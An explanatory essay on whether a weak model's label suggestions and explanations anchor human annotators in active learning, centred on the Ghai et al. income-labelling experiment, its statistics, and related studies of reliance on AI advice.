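# How a weak model's explanations can anchor the people who label its data

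## What annotators are shown, and when following a model makes labels worse

Supervised machine learning needs examples paired with answers. The people who supply these answers are called annotators, and the answers are called labels. For example, a radiologist may mark which scans show a tumour, or a crowd worker may mark whether a product review is favourable. To judge the labels, researchers compare them with a ground truth, a reference answer that they treat as correct, such as an official record or the settled verdict of several experts.

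Labelling is slow and expensive, so many projects have a model produce a label suggestion, which the annotator confirms or corrects. Some systems add an explanation, which is whatever the designers display as the model's reasons for that prediction, such as a bar chart of the most influential features, a highlighted patch of an image, or a paragraph of written reasoning. An annotator who sees bad reasons may catch a bad prediction, but reasons can also persuade people of things that are false. The danger looks greatest with a naive model, which is so early in its training that its predictions and reasons are both poor, and with annotators who have little task knowledge and so would not label well unaided.

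### Three ways of asking for a label

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) separates the effect of showing annotators a model's label from the effect of showing them its explanation. Annotators judged whether a person in a census database earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only the person's profile, with age, education, occupation and so on, and was asked about the person's income. A second group also saw the model's label and was asked whether it was correct. A third group saw the profile, the label and an explanation in the form of a bar chart of the five features that had pushed the prediction furthest up or down.

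A study needs to show annotators the item alone, the item with the model's label, and the item with both the label and the explanation. If it compares only the item alone with the full display, and people make more mistakes with the full display, the label could have caused the whole increase. The explanation's own effect is the difference between showing the label alone with the item and showing the label with the explanation.

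The effects of a model's answer and its explanation can also be separated within a single person. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people abstract visual puzzles (Raven matrices, in which a grid of shapes has one panel missing). People answered alone, then saw the model's answer and could revise, then saw an explanation and could revise again. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer and barely changed after the explanation, at 48.8%. The explanation mostly made people surer of their answers. Their confidence stayed about the same when the model's answer appeared (3.66, then 3.61 on a five-point scale) and rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

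In staged designs, someone who has committed to a first answer may cling to it, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Staged designs also differ from most real labelling work. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), labelling pipelines commonly show annotators the model's recommendation before they have answered independently.

### Which items reach the annotator

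The harm that suggestions can do depends on how often they are wrong, which depends on how the project picks items to label. In active learning, the training procedure picks the items from which the model is likely to learn most, rather than a random sample. The most common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the items for which the model's predictions are least certain.

A spam filter trained on a handful of messages might give five new messages these probabilities of being spam: 0.97, 0.88, 0.52, 0.31 and 0.04. Uncertainty sampling sends the 0.52 message to the annotator. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 0.999 bits for the 0.52 message (the maximum is 1) and 0.19 bits for the 0.97 message. The annotator answers "not spam", and the procedure retrains the filter on that label and picks again using the new probabilities. It may never pick the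 0.97 message, because the filter would probably learn nothing new from the answer.

This can save a lot of labelling. But if the filter's probabilities are accurate, its suggestion of "spam" for the 0.52 message has only a 52% chance of being right. The filter could be right on 90% of all mail and still be right on only about half of the messages the annotator sees.

People tend to find these items hard too. In a study by Ghai and colleagues, participants who had completed 20 practice trials matched the ground truth on about 65% of the profiles that an early model had queried. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, reached 75%. Active-learning research, however, often assumes that annotators never make mistakes.

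### Anchoring, and what resembles it

Anchoring is the shift of a judgement towards a value that the person has just considered. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked for an estimate. The median was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The value can also come from the person's own half-finished reasoning. Students had five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, which is 40,320. Their median estimate was 2,250, while students who saw the same product in ascending order gave a median of 512.

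They explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. In a later version of this account, they stop at the edge nearest the anchor of the range of values they find plausible. People who know less have a wider range, so anchoring should affect them more.

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), noted that adjustment doesn't explain why anchors work even when they already lie inside the plausible range, where a person has no reason to adjust. They proposed selective search instead, which they called "selective accessibility". To decide whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 metres, a person considers the possibility that it is 150 metres tall and recalls facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind easily when the person is asked for an estimate. In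 a test with 32 students, high and low anchors drove estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions concerned the same dimension of a building, but only 0.24 apart when the first concerned, say, height and the second width. If the number alone caused the effect, the two differences should have been about equal.

Neither account is secure. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction they derived from the adjustment account, that people with less time to adjust should anchor more strongly. They did not find this effect in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. They regard selective accessibility as already falsified, and FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a failed replication in that line of work. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective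 Accessibility Exist* defends both mechanisms.

Researchers disagree about what causes anchoring, but its effect on numerical estimates appears reliably, including in two of the four studies. One of the other two is directly relevant to labelling. Sixty people chose between two answers about how many letters "b" a display contained, sometimes after a hint that was closer to the wrong answer. The hint made no detectable difference, but the sample was smaller than planned, so the result can't settle much. Still, most psychological research on anchoring concerns estimates on a numerical scale, and an annotator choosing between two labels has no intermediate values to shift towards.

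Researchers who apply the word "anchoring" to label suggestions usually use it more loosely. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes an annotator who first asks whether the suggested label is right and considers other labels only if it isn't. Selective search describes this behavior better than adjustment does. It also gives a particular reason to worry about explanations, because an explanation lists facts that fit the anchor, so the annotator doesn't have to look for them.

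Automation bias, the tendency to accept an output without the usual checking because a machine produced it, leads to similar behaviour from a different cause. Anchoring does not need trust in the source, since the wheel of fortune had no authority and still moved people's estimates. In principle, an experimenter could tell the two apart by attributing the same suggestion to a random draw, which should eliminate automation bias but not anchoring. An experiment that varies only whether the suggestion appears can't separate them, so "anchoring" in its results means that people moved towards the model's answer, whatever the cause.

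Moving towards the model's answer is sometimes sensible, just as it is sensible for a junior doctor to follow a senior colleague who is usually right. The usual definitions, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also uses, don't allow for this. They define over-reliance as following a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) object that this grades people on luck. Someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to a model that is right 99.999% of the time would count as relying inappropriately on the rare occasion when the model is wrong. They propose grading the strategy instead, so that deference is appropriate when the model is more likely to be right than the person is. That seems a fairer test of an annotator, but a wrong label does the same damage to a dataset whether or not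 the annotator had good grounds for it.

### When following the model costs accuracy

A few symbols make the trade explicit. Suppose there are two possible labels, and let

- m be the share of the items shown on which the model is right,
- h be the probability that the annotator, working alone, is right,
- a be the rate at which the annotator adopts right predictions,
- b be the rate at which the annotator adopts wrong ones.

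An annotator who does not adopt a prediction falls back on his or her own judgement. Where the model is right, the label comes out right if the annotator adopts the prediction, or declines it and gets there anyway, which gives a + (1−a)h. Where the model is wrong, the annotator has to decline the prediction and also judge correctly, which gives (1−b)h. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur:

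label accuracy = m[a + (1−a)h] + (1−m)(1−b)h

An annotator who ignores the model (a = b = 0) scores h, and one who copies every prediction (a = b = 1) scores m. One who could always tell right predictions from wrong ones (a = 1, b = 0) would score m + (1−m)h, which is better than either. Fok gives an example of this last case for images with a thousand possible labels, where a person who is right 80% of the time reaches 82% when paired with a model that is right 10% of the time. Even a model that is usually wrong helps if its errors are obvious, so it matters a lot how hard an explanation is to check.

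Now add an explanation that raises a by A and b by B. The annotator adopts more right predictions, but would have got a share h of those items right anyway, so the gain is m·A·(1−h). The annotator also adopts more wrong predictions, and loses the share h that he or she would have labelled correctly, which costs (1−m)·B·h. Labels get worse when

m·A·(1−h) < (1−m)·B·h

With h = 0.65, roughly the income annotators' accuracy, and m = 0.5, roughly the model's accuracy on items chosen by uncertainty sampling, the gain is 0.175A and the loss is 0.325B. The explanation therefore improves accuracy only if A is more than about 1.9 times B. If it makes people ten percentage points more likely to adopt the model's predictions, whether right or wrong, accuracy falls by 1.5 points. At m = 0.9, the gain is 0.315A and the loss is 0.065B, so A needs to be only about a fifth of B. Even indiscriminate copying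 then helps, because it moves accuracy from 65% towards 90%. In general, when A equals B, the explanation lowers accuracy exactly when m < h, meaning that the model is less accurate than the annotator on the items shown.

The ratio of A to B at which an explanation breaks even, for annotators of differing skill:

| Model right on | h = 0.55 | h = 0.65 | h = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of items shown | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
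| 70% of items shown | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 90% of items shown | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Skilled annotators face the highest bar because they have the most correct answers to lose, though intuition suggests that explanations endanger the people who know least. For weak annotators to be harmed more, an explanation has to raise their b by a lot relative to their a. Whether it does depends on how people read explanations, which algebra can't determine. The income-labelling experiment found a pattern of this kind.

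This calculation assumes that h is the same on the items the model gets right and the items it gets wrong, which often won't be true. If annotators are right on 75% of the items the model gets right and 55% of those it gets wrong, the break-even ratio at m = 0.5 rises from 1.9 to 2.2. If those two figures are swapped, it falls to 1.7. The ratio therefore shifts, but the conclusion holds. The formula also assumes that whether annotators adopt a suggestion is unrelated to whether they would have been right without it, which is probably too pessimistic. In the staged experiment of Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting answer. If confident people are more often right, annotators will replace fewer correct answers with wrong suggestions than the formula implies.

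### Why agreement is a poor guide

Counting how often annotators agree with a model is easy and requires no ground truth, but it reveals very little about the quality of the labels. Raising either a or b increases agreement, while only raising a improves accuracy. The explanation that added ten points to each rate at m = 0.5 raises agreement by five points but lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. An explanation that left a unchanged and cut b by ten points would lower agreement by about three points and raise accuracy by the same amount.

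Schoeffer and colleagues show how widely accuracy can vary at the same rate of agreement with a model. Suppose a model is right on seven items out of ten, and a person's final answers match it on seven. The person's accuracy is 100% if the three departures fall on the model's wrong predictions, but 40% if all three fall on right ones. They also describe two hypothetical explanations that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, although agreement falls from 50% to 30% with one and rises from 50% to 90% with the other.

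Some agreement is also coincidence. With only two labels, if an annotator and a model both get an item wrong, they must have chosen the same label. In the early-stage income task, annotators who never saw the model's label still matched it 55.0% of the time. Wrong agreement, accepting a false prediction, therefore includes mistakes the annotator would have made alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) rules out any inference about reliance when a person's first answer already matches the advice.

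It is more informative to report behaviour on right and wrong predictions separately. Cohen and colleagues did so in two further experiments, in which the model was right on six questions out of ten. On logic questions from the American law-school admission test, a language model's explanation raised agreement with right predictions from 62.5% to 89.2%. It also raised the rate at which people found the correct answer despite a wrong prediction, from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. On visual puzzles, people with explanations from a language model agreed with right predictions almost as often, 84.2% of the time, but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. That was the lowest recovery of the four displays, though the differences between displays were not statistically significant. (These were multiple-choice questions, so a person could reject a wrong answer and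 still pick another wrong one. With two labels, rejecting a wrong prediction is enough.)

Agreement among annotators has the same weakness. The standard measure for two people is Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two annotators each get 65% of a balanced two-class set right, with independent errors, they agree on 54.5% of items. Chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is only 0.09. If both instead copy a model that is right half the time, their accuracy falls to 50% but kappa rises to 1, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and not for agreement caused by a suggestion both annotators saw.

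In practice agreement and accuracy can rise together. Beck and colleagues had 21 students sort German tweets about Covid-19 measures into four categories. The group without suggestions was 71% accurate on the control tweets, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's for more than two annotators) of 0.48. The two groups with suggestions reached 91% and 83%, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.65. But the suggestions on those tweets were right 97% and 94% of the time, and the control tweets came from the same 200 expert-labelled tweets used to build the model. On tweets held out from training, the model was right 68% of the time. With m at 0.68 and h at 0.71, annotators who copied indiscriminately would have agreed with each other far more often but labelled no more accurately.

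## The income-labelling experiment that found the effect

In Ghai and colleagues' income task, annotators who knew the task labelled better when they saw the model's explanations than when they saw only its label. Annotators who didn't know the task labelled worse with explanations and were more inclined to accept the model's mistakes. The researchers had expected explanations to help this second group most. They compared labelling to teaching, where a pupil's working shows the teacher what went wrong, and thought a bad reason might likewise expose a bad prediction to someone who couldn't have found the answer alone. The result comes from 36 people and a long series of statistical tests, so the details of the design matter more than usual.

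### A model that starts with two profiles

The profiles came from the Adult Income dataset, a widely used extract from American census records. The dataset covers 48,842 people, according to *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023), a dissertation that also describes the experiment. The records date from 1994 and mark who earned more than $50,000, a threshold the researchers raised to $80,000 to allow for inflation. The researchers told participants that the model would sort a firm's customers by income so that the firm could target a service.

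The model was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Each annotator trained a separate copy, which began with two labelled profiles. The researchers kept only starting pairs that produced a model between 50% and 55% accurate, so that every model began worse than its annotator. Most people in the data earn less than $80,000, so always answering "below" would have been more accurate than these models. After each new label, the program retrained the model and used uncertainty sampling to pick the next profile.

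Each person labelled 20 profiles for this early model and 20 for a late one, in random order. To make the late model, the researchers took the same starting pair and ran 200 further queries, supplying the correct answers themselves. In their simulations, accuracy had levelled off by that point. Participants knew they were teaching two versions of the system but not which had been trained more.

The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 37 who finished, one failed both attention checks, which left 12 in each of the three groups. The profile group saw only the profile, the label group saw the profile and label, and the explanation group saw the profile, label and bar chart. Everyone first practised on 20 profiles, with the right answer revealed after each, and could consult a document giving the chance of a high income for every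 feature value. The experiment used each person's score on those 20 profiles as its measure of task knowledge.

### What a bar in the chart meant

A logistic regression multiplies each of a person's feature values by that feature's coefficient, then adds the products and a constant, the intercept, to get a total z. It estimates the probability of a high income as 1/(1 + e^−z) and predicts a high income if z is above zero. The chart showed the products as bars and included only the five longest, in green if they pushed the prediction towards an income above $80,000 and red if they pushed it towards one below. An orange bar showed the intercept, or base chance.

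For example, an invented profile and invented coefficients might give these bars:

| Feature | Person's value | Coefficient | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 16 | 0.10 | +1.6 |
| Hours worked per week | 50 | 0.02 | +1.0 |
| Executive job | 1 (yes) | 0.80 | +0.8 |
| Divorced | 1 (yes) | −0.50 | −0.5 |
| Age | 40 | 0.01 | +0.4 |
| Base chance | | | −4.0 |

The total is −0.7, which corresponds to a 33% chance of a high income, so the model predicts "below $80,000" even though four of the five features point upwards. The base chance is strongly negative because high incomes are uncommon. The real charts sometimes had this shape, which confused annotators. One objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000".

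For a logistic regression, such bars show exactly how the model reached its prediction. (For more complicated models, such as neural networks, a separate method has to estimate the bars.) But the model's coefficients can still be absurd. With only two labelled people to learn from, the model attributes their difference in income to every other difference between them. If the high earner happens to be divorced and the low earner married, the model will treat divorce as a reason to expect a high income. An annotator who knows something about incomes may notice this, as did one who asked "how is divorce a positive thing", but an annotator who knows less may not.

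### Small differences on average

The group averages were as follows. Each figure for the annotators covers 240 judgements, 20 by each of 12 people.

| Model | Group | Matched the model | Labelled correctly | Model's accuracy after 20 labels | Model's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Profile | 55.0% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 13.7 |
| Early | Label | 58.3% | 62.1% | 64.2% | 11.7 |
| Early | Explanation | 62.9% | 63.3% | 64.0% | 11.8 |
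| Late | Profile | 47.9% | 54.2% | 80.4% | 0.1 |
| Late | Label | 55.8% | 58.8% | 80.8% | 0.2 |
| Late | Explanation | 60.0% | 55.0% | 80.3% | −0.2 |

With the early model, the explanation group matched 11 more predictions than the label group and got three more labels right. With the late model, it matched ten more predictions but got nine fewer labels right. Because there are only two possible labels, each extra agreement adds a correct label if the prediction is right and removes one if it is wrong. If each model was equally accurate on both groups' profiles, seven of the 11 extra agreements with the early model were with right predictions and four were with wrong ones, while nearly all ten extra agreements with the late model were with wrong predictions.

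The numbers are too small to make this an alarming result for the late model. Even if all the judgements were independent, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about 4.5 percentage points, as large as the differences themselves. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The trained models did not differ significantly between the groups either. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the late task added only 20 new labels to 202 correct ones, so even a careless annotator could have done little damage. The early models were more exposed to labelling errors, yet they improved by about 12 points even though a third or more of their new labels were wrong. The researchers had expected a gain of 10 to 20 points, based on simulations with perfect labels. A logistic regression with few features apparently tolerates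 a lot of labelling error over so short a run. But anyone who used these labels to test a model or train another one would inherit the mistakes.

### Opposite effects on strong and weak annotators

The main finding, which the averages don't show, is that the explanation's effect on accuracy depended on the annotator's knowledge. Ghai and colleagues measured knowledge by practice score and ran regressions that let the effect of each display vary with it, accounting for each person's repeated judgements. The effect of seeing the explanation, compared with seeing the label alone, became more favourable as knowledge rose (β = 0.67, p = 0.03). Knowledge and accuracy are both shares of profiles judged correctly, so for an annotator who scored ten points higher in practice, the explanation's effect on accuracy was about 6.7 points more favourable.

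Across both tasks combined, the explanation group was 1.3 points less accurate than the label group. If the two groups had similar practice scores, the estimate implies that explanations raised accuracy by about five points for someone ten points above average in knowledge and lowered it by about eight points for someone ten points below.

Agreement with the model followed the reverse pattern. Explanations raised it more among people who knew less, though the evidence was marginal (β = −0.75, p = 0.10). The researchers also calculated the share of accepted predictions that were wrong. Explanations raised that share for people with low knowledge and lowered it for people with high knowledge (β = −0.89, p = 0.05). The study found no such pattern in mistaken rejections, so the harm seems to come from wrong predictions that people accepted.

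The share of accepted predictions that are wrong can rise because people accept more wrong predictions or because they accept fewer right ones. Only the first would be anchoring. The result for overall agreement favours the first explanation, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.10). The published results don't include acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions, broken down by knowledge, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

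The annotators' comments hint at the mechanism. People in the label group mostly wrote about the person's job, as in "Craft repair likely doesn't pay more than 80000." People in the explanation group wrote about a wider range of features, such as marital status, age and gender. They left 258 comments over 480 judgements. Of those comments, 142 contained usable feedback, including 81 requests for some feature to count for more or less. These requests usually dealt with a single feature. Only one participant asked for a feature that the chart had left out.

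So the chart changed what people thought about, as the selective-search account of anchoring would predict. This may help knowledgeable annotators by drawing their attention to a feature the model has got wrong. But it may lead people who would otherwise have judged by occupation, a rough but sensible rule, to use worse cues instead. The comments can't confirm this second possibility because the researchers did not break them down by annotators' knowledge.

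### Less trust, more agreement

After each task, annotators rated on a five-point scale how much they would trust the model in actual use. For the early model, the average was 2.42 in the explanation group, 3.14 in the profile group and 3.83 in the label group. Annotators in the explanation group rightly trusted the model least, but their labels matched its predictions most often.

Low trust in a model doesn't show that its predictions have stopped influencing the labels. Annotators used the questionnaire to rate whether the model was good enough to deploy, but in the labelling task they had to judge one person's income. An annotator can conclude from the bars that the model is poor and still have no better guide when the next profile arrives. The two averages may also reflect different people, with sceptics lowering the trust score and others raising agreement.

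Other researchers keep the two measures apart for this reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes trust from reliance, and compares people's reported reliance with how often they use a system's predictions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) found a related gap. They asked 200 people who had worked with a model's predictions how they had made their decisions. Only 16 said they had mainly followed the model, and 80 described using the data without mentioning the model. Yet people were about equally accurate whether or not they mentioned using the model, and in both datasets, they did better when their model happened to be more accurate.

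Ghai and colleagues present the trust ratings as a benefit of explanations, because trust in the explanation group rose from 2.42 for the early model to 2.99 for the late one. In the label group it fell from 3.83 to 2.71, although the late model was about 16 points more accurate. People in the label group may have blamed the late model for their own lower scores, since its profiles were harder and the program told them after every ten profiles how often their answers had matched the census. However, the formal test of calibration compared the explanation group with the profile group, whose members had never seen a prediction and had little basis for rating their trust in the model.

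Annotators also rated the explanations. Overall, they gave higher ratings to explanations for correct predictions than to those for wrong ones (p < 0.01). This difference did not appear among the predictions they accepted, and there was only weak evidence of it among those they rejected (p = 0.10).

This weakens the hope that people can spot a bad prediction by the reasons given for it. If people rate an explanation highly when they agree with the prediction, and agree more often with correct predictions, then explanations for correct predictions will get higher ratings overall, but the ratings will add no information beyond whether people agreed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes similar behavior in earlier research, though with correct answers. People who saw a flawed explanation for a correct answer mostly tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the answer. With only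 12 raters, though, Ghai and colleagues could easily have missed a modest difference among accepted predictions.

Explanations also required more effort. Average satisfaction was highest in the profile group (4.23 in the early task) and lowest in the explanation group (3.31). The drop was mostly among people with a low Need for Cognition, a psychological measure of how much someone tends to engage in demanding thought, which the researchers assessed with two questions. These people also reported a heavier workload than others, except in the label group, where participants only had to accept or reject a prediction.

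Need for Cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy hard thinking, changed how annotators felt about explanations, but the researchers report no such effect on accuracy or agreement. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that people who dislike hard thinking are the ones who get anchored because they look at the chart without checking it. Explanations did increase the reported workload of people with some knowledge of AI, which may mean that they examined the charts more carefully.

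### How much 36 people can establish

Only the comparison between the label and explanation groups isolates the effect of the explanation, so the interaction with knowledge is estimated from 24 people. Collecting forty judgements from each person measures that person's accuracy more precisely, but it doesn't add people with different levels of knowledge. The 95% interval for the accuracy coefficient runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.2, so the true effect could be a small fraction of the estimate. In a study this small, an interaction reaches significance only if its estimate is large, so significant estimates tend to be exaggerated.

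Such questions can require hundreds of participants. Before asking people to correct a model's explanations, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* that they needed at least 330 participants, each judging 40 images, for an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium interaction. Their design had different variables, so the figure doesn't transfer exactly, but it is more than ten times the number of participants behind the knowledge effect.

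The published charts make the pattern look firmer than it is. They divide the annotators into high and low performers at the median practice score, so each bar represents only six people on average. The split also counts people just above the median as knowledgeable, even though they scored about the same as people just below it. The regressions used the full scores, so the split doesn't affect the p-values.

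A different problem with the p-values is the number of tests. Ghai and colleagues analysed 11 outcomes, from the model's accuracy to the annotators' workload. For each one, they began with interactions between the display and four factors: the model's stage, task knowledge, experience with AI, and Need for Cognition. Each interaction compares two groups with a third, giving two coefficients per interaction and 88 in all. If the displays made no difference to anyone, about four would still fall below 0.05 by chance. The researchers report seven at 0.05 or lower, including three that round to 0.05.

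The knowledge effect could still be real. The results for accuracy, agreement and wrong agreement all point the same way, and accuracy and agreement are obvious things to test. But the three results come from the same labels, so they don't confirm the effect independently. For example, an annotator who accepts more wrong predictions must also be less accurate.

The researchers also dropped interactions that were not significant and then reported p-values from the reduced regression. Those p-values are too small because the calculation assumes the remaining terms were chosen before anyone saw the data. This matters for a result at p = 0.03 and could determine whether one at p = 0.05 counts as significant.

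The practice score, used to measure knowledge, was based on only twenty profiles, so someone whose true accuracy is 65% could easily score anything from 45% to 85%. Random error like this usually hides an interaction and seldom creates one, so it isn't a good explanation of the finding. A more serious concern is that the score also reflects effort, because workers could choose whether to use the correct answers and reference document they were given. A worker who rushed through the practice would get a low score, then perhaps rush through the main task and take a neat chart as a reason to click "correct". The researchers assigned the displays at random but couldn't assign knowledge, so the effect found among less knowledgeable workers may partly be due to low effort.

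The groups also had slightly different tasks, because the profile group had no prediction to confirm or reject. Any difference between it and the other groups therefore combines the effect of seeing a label with the effect of being asked to confirm one. Comparing the label and explanation groups avoids this problem but has a smaller one, since only the explanation group had to rate the model's reasons. Rating the reasons might make people more critical, or might make them take the reasons more seriously.

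Finally, agreement can grow because the model learns from the annotator's labels. By the last query of the early task, 19 of the model's 21 labels came from the person it was being compared with, so its predictions increasingly reflected that person's beliefs. In the late task, the annotator had supplied only 19 of 221 labels. The explanation group's lead in agreement over the label group was nearly the same in both tasks, at 4.6 and 4.2 points, so the model's learning from the annotator probably doesn't explain that lead.

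### A naive model and a mature one

The experiment doesn't show that a naive model's explanations anchor people more than a mature model's do. Ghai and colleagues found an interaction between explanations and the annotator's knowledge, but they report none between explanations and the model's stage for agreement or accuracy, and the raw difference in agreement hardly changed between stages. Their warning about anchoring to "a naive model's" judgement is still sensible, because a naive model makes more mistakes.

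Explanations do the most harm when annotators are more accurate than the model on the items they see, so they should have done more harm in the early task. The profile group was right on two-thirds of the profiles in that task, against 54.2% in the late one. If anything, the raw accuracies show the opposite pattern, because the explanation group did slightly better than the label group in the early task and worse in the late one. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the risk goes away as the model matures.

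Uncertainty sampling may explain this. The late model was right on about 80% of all profiles, but on the ones annotators saw, it may have been little more reliable than an early model. Those profiles were also harder for people to judge. To separate the effect of the model's maturity from that of the profiles' difficulty, an experimenter would have to show people the same profiles with explanations from an early and a late model.

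### Whether later studies agree

No direct replication of the experiment appears to exist. Ghai's dissertation reports the original results again, without new participants. The closest comparison is a study by Alufaisan and colleagues, which also used census incomes and three similar displays, with 50 people in each group. Its explanations were rules stating which features were enough to determine the prediction. People who saw a census prediction were more accurate than those who didn't, but adding the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.28). People also didn't follow the model more often when they saw an explanation.

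This is consistent with the income-labelling result, where explanations also had little effect on average. The effect appeared only when the analysis accounted for participants' knowledge, which Alufaisan and colleagues did not test. Their conditions were also more favourable, because they drew profiles at random, so the model was right on about 84% of the census cases people saw, and participants learned the correct answer after every decision. Annotators in a real project seldom get that feedback, because they are hired to label data that has no labels yet.

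In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% on average, with a 95% interval from no change to 33%. But their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ between right and wrong advice. By the earlier calculation, explanations that work like this harm only people who are more accurate than the model.

The most relevant study that tested people's knowledge is *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), in which 136 people identified birds from photographs. A preliminary test on six species divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Everyone first named each bird without help, then saw the model's answer with an explanation and answered again. The model was right on six of the 12 birds, and its explanations were wrong for half of its right answers and half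 of its wrong ones. For some people the explanation was a written description of the bird's features, and for others it was the three most similar photographs.

When people started with a wrong answer and the model was right, a correct explanation made them more likely to switch. This effect was larger among non-experts (p = 0.05 for descriptions and p = 0.03 for photographs), so non-experts do respond to the quality of an explanation, at least when it supports a correct answer. Experts shown written descriptions were better at keeping a right answer when the model was wrong.

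The study leaves unclear whether bad explanations are especially likely to make non-experts abandon a right answer. The researchers found no significant interaction, but for the written descriptions the regression gave coefficients as extreme as −17 with p-values of 0.98. Values like these usually mean that one group had almost no examples of one outcome, in which case the regression can't estimate the interaction. Non-experts also had few right answers to abandon. Since everyone saw explanations, the study can't show how the same people would have behaved with the label alone.

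Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, report on the same task with the same number of participants, so their paper is probably a further analysis of the same data rather than a second confirmation. They also examine cognitive style (whether someone handles words or pictures more easily) and find that it affects decisions differently for written and visual explanations.

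Researchers can also study the effect of knowledge by changing the task instead of sorting people by their practice scores. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people a classifier's readings of handwritten digits, either in familiar numerals or in those of the Kannada script from southern India. Unfamiliar numerals changed how long people took and how correct and helpful they found the explanations, for both right and wrong classifications. Low scorers in a practice test may just be careless, but people who can't read Kannada lack the knowledge however hard they try. Applying this method to labelling, with and without explanations, would therefore isolate the effect of knowledge better than practice scores can.

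*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises two studies of deliberately wrong explanations. In a bird-identification study, they lowered accuracy, mostly for non-experts. In a study of architectural styles, they also left people worse at the task once the model was gone. In a labelling project, that second result would mean worse labels even on items shown without a model's suggestion. The paper cautions that both studies measured the joint accuracy of person and model, so the explanations may have changed how people relied on the model rather than what they understood. Either change would lower the quality of the labels.

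This work makes it plausible that task knowledge changes how explanations affect people. But none of it repeats the comparison that made the income experiment interesting, which was between the label alone and the label with its reasons, among people whose knowledge the experimenters had measured.

### The proposed remedies

Ghai and colleagues suggest several ways to weaken the anchoring, none of which they tested. An annotator could judge the item before seeing the explanation. This protects the first answer but loses some of the time a suggestion is supposed to save. The system could start with a simple explanation and offer detail on request, which mainly reduces the workload. It could also adapt to the annotator, even showing no explanation to people unlikely to benefit. Judging by the experiment, these would be the people with low practice scores, though a 20-item test would misclassify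 many of them.

Their other main suggestion is a partial explanation that doesn't reveal the prediction, such as a few of the top features without the label. Bar charts make this difficult. In the invented example above, the bars add up to "below $80,000", but without the base chance they add up to +3.3, which points firmly to "above". An annotator who tried to infer the hidden label from that chart would get it wrong, and might be anchored to an answer the model never gave. Written reasons can also reveal the label through their wording, a problem that *Closing the Loop* (2023) examined when it showed annotators a language model's reasoning without its verdict.

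*Selective Explanations* (2023) tested a related idea, using human input to choose which parts of an explanation to show. When the experimenters drew the items at random, these shorter explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. On a fixed set of items they made no significant difference, and the trend was slightly negative. The researchers trusted the random-draw result more because a fixed set can favour one display by chance. Both versions showed the model's prediction, so the experiment tested the effect of shortening the explanation, not of hiding the label.

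## How far the model's label alone moves annotators

In the income experiment, annotators who saw the model's label without an explanation matched it slightly more often than those who saw no label, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Much larger studies have since examined label suggestions without explanations, and the effect they report depends heavily on the task, and also on how the researchers measure it.

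### Students who corrected their model

An early study found, reassuringly, that students' acceptance of a model's suggested labels barely changed between rounds. Before 2021, researchers had mostly tested label suggestions on experts, who seemed to resist the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues tested whether untrained people would resist them too, using German tweets about Covid-19 measures. One group of students received suggestions from a fixed model and accepted 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second. Another group had a model that kept learning from each student's own labels, and accepted 68% and 69%. If the students had grown too trusting, acceptance should have risen.

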